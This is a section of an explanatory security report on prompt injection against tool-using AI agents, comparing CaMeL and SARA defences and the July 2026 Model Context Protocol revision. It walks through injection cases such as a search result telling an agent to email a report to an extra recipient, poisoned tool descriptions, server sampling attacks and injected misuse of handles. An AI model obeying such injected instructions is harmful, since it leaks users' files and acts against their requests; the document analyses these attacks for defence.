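Some designs avoid asking the user about most tool calls by choosing the calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes the best-known of these, CaMeL, which uses two models. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that lists the calls to make. The reading model extracts information from emails and web pages but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each call against security rules.

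*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result includes an instruction to send a copy to someone else. Under a fixed plan, the agent searches, takes the file and sends it to Alice. The instruction can't add another email, because the plan has no step for it and the model that reads the instruction has no email tool.

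In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This 7-percentage-point loss is far smaller than the 32 points Maloyan and Namiot measured for strict separation, although the tasks were different. The CaMeL result is from 2025, and models that write better plans may have narrowed the gap since then.

This protection need not weaken as the agent gains tools. If a plan has three calls, untrusted text can't add a fourth, whether the agent has ten tools or a thousand. The chance that an injection adds a call is zero at every entry point, so adding entry points doesn't raise it. This holds only if the software that runs the plan has no exploitable flaw.

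The guarantee covers which calls the agent makes, but an attacker can still influence the data in them. A false web page can lead to a false summary or the wrong hotel booking. If the user asks the agent to email everyone named in the minutes of a meeting, someone who can edit the minutes can add a recipient. CaMeL's rules can block some of these cases, for example by refusing to send a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document. But someone has to write suitable rules for each new tool, so this part of the work grows with the number of tools.

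Tool descriptions are another gap, which widens as users connect more servers. The planning model reads the descriptions before it plans, so a malicious description can change the plan. A host with a plan-first design therefore still needs vetted servers and pinned descriptions.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent fixing a bug may not know which file to change until it has read an error message, and its next step may depend on what it finds in that file. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a more flexible method, SARA, for such tasks. SARA lets untrusted text influence what the agent tries to do, but before a call with real consequences, it checks whether the user's request and the steps it has already authorised support that call. For example, it would let the agent use a file name found in a search but not a new recipient suggested by the same results.

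Across four main test settings, attacks on agents with SARA succeeded at most 0.63% of the time. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 110 attempts. SARA offers no guarantee like CaMeL's because it relies on interpreting text, which it can get wrong. SARA also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it leaves the same gap as CaMeL.

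### Duties that the July 2026 revision moved to developers

Protections in the protocol can also scale well, because every server that follows the protocol benefits from them. The 28 July 2026 revision strengthened some of these protections and replaced others with duties for developers.

The revision improved security by ending protocol-level sessions. Previously, an attacker who stole a session's identifier could pose as the user, and Zavodchik and colleagues count the removal of this risk among the revision's main benefits. The revision also began to phase out sampling, which lets a server send its own prompt to the host's model. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time, more often than any other kind, and none of the three hosts they examined showed users that the prompt came from a server. However, sampling will remain available for at least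 twelve months, so existing hosts may stay exposed until their developers remove it.

Without sessions, a server needs another way to remember what a user was doing. It can create a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and return it to the model, which includes it in later calls. Server developers have new things to check because of this and other changes. The table draws on accounts by Zavodchik and colleagues and by Kale.

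| New or expanded feature | What the server's developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Handles | Check that the handle belongs to the user who sends it |
| Unfinished work that the host stores and returns | Detect any changes made to it in the meantime |
| Extra information attached to each request | Never accept it as proof of who the user is |
| Tool names repeated in the request's header | Reject requests whose header and body disagree |
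| Long-running tasks | Tie each task to a user and limit the resources it can use |
| Interactive panels | Remove harmful code from stored content before displaying it |

If developers, rather than the protocol, have to provide a protection, the work must be done thousands of times instead of once, and each server a user adds is another chance for a mistake.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to treat data returned to them as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect that data from tampering if it affects what a user may do. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents a component of the official Python SDK that seals this data before it leaves the server and verifies it on return, so developers who use it don't have to invent their own protection. The new specification also defines a standard error for requests whose header and body don't match. Given these protections,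 Zavodchik goes too far in SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) by saying that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them. Zavodchik and colleagues work for Akamai, which sells security for MCP, and they wrote before the final release.

Kale is most concerned about handles because the model reads them as part of the conversation, so an injection might get the agent to reveal one. Kale argues that a stolen handle works as a valid credential, but this is true only on badly built servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity and recommends storing each one with the user's verified identity. An attacker who sends a stolen handle from another account would then gain no access.

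This check doesn't stop an injection from misusing a handle through the user's own agent. If the agent follows an injected instruction to change the delivery address on a shopping cart, the server receives a valid handle from the right user, so the check passes.
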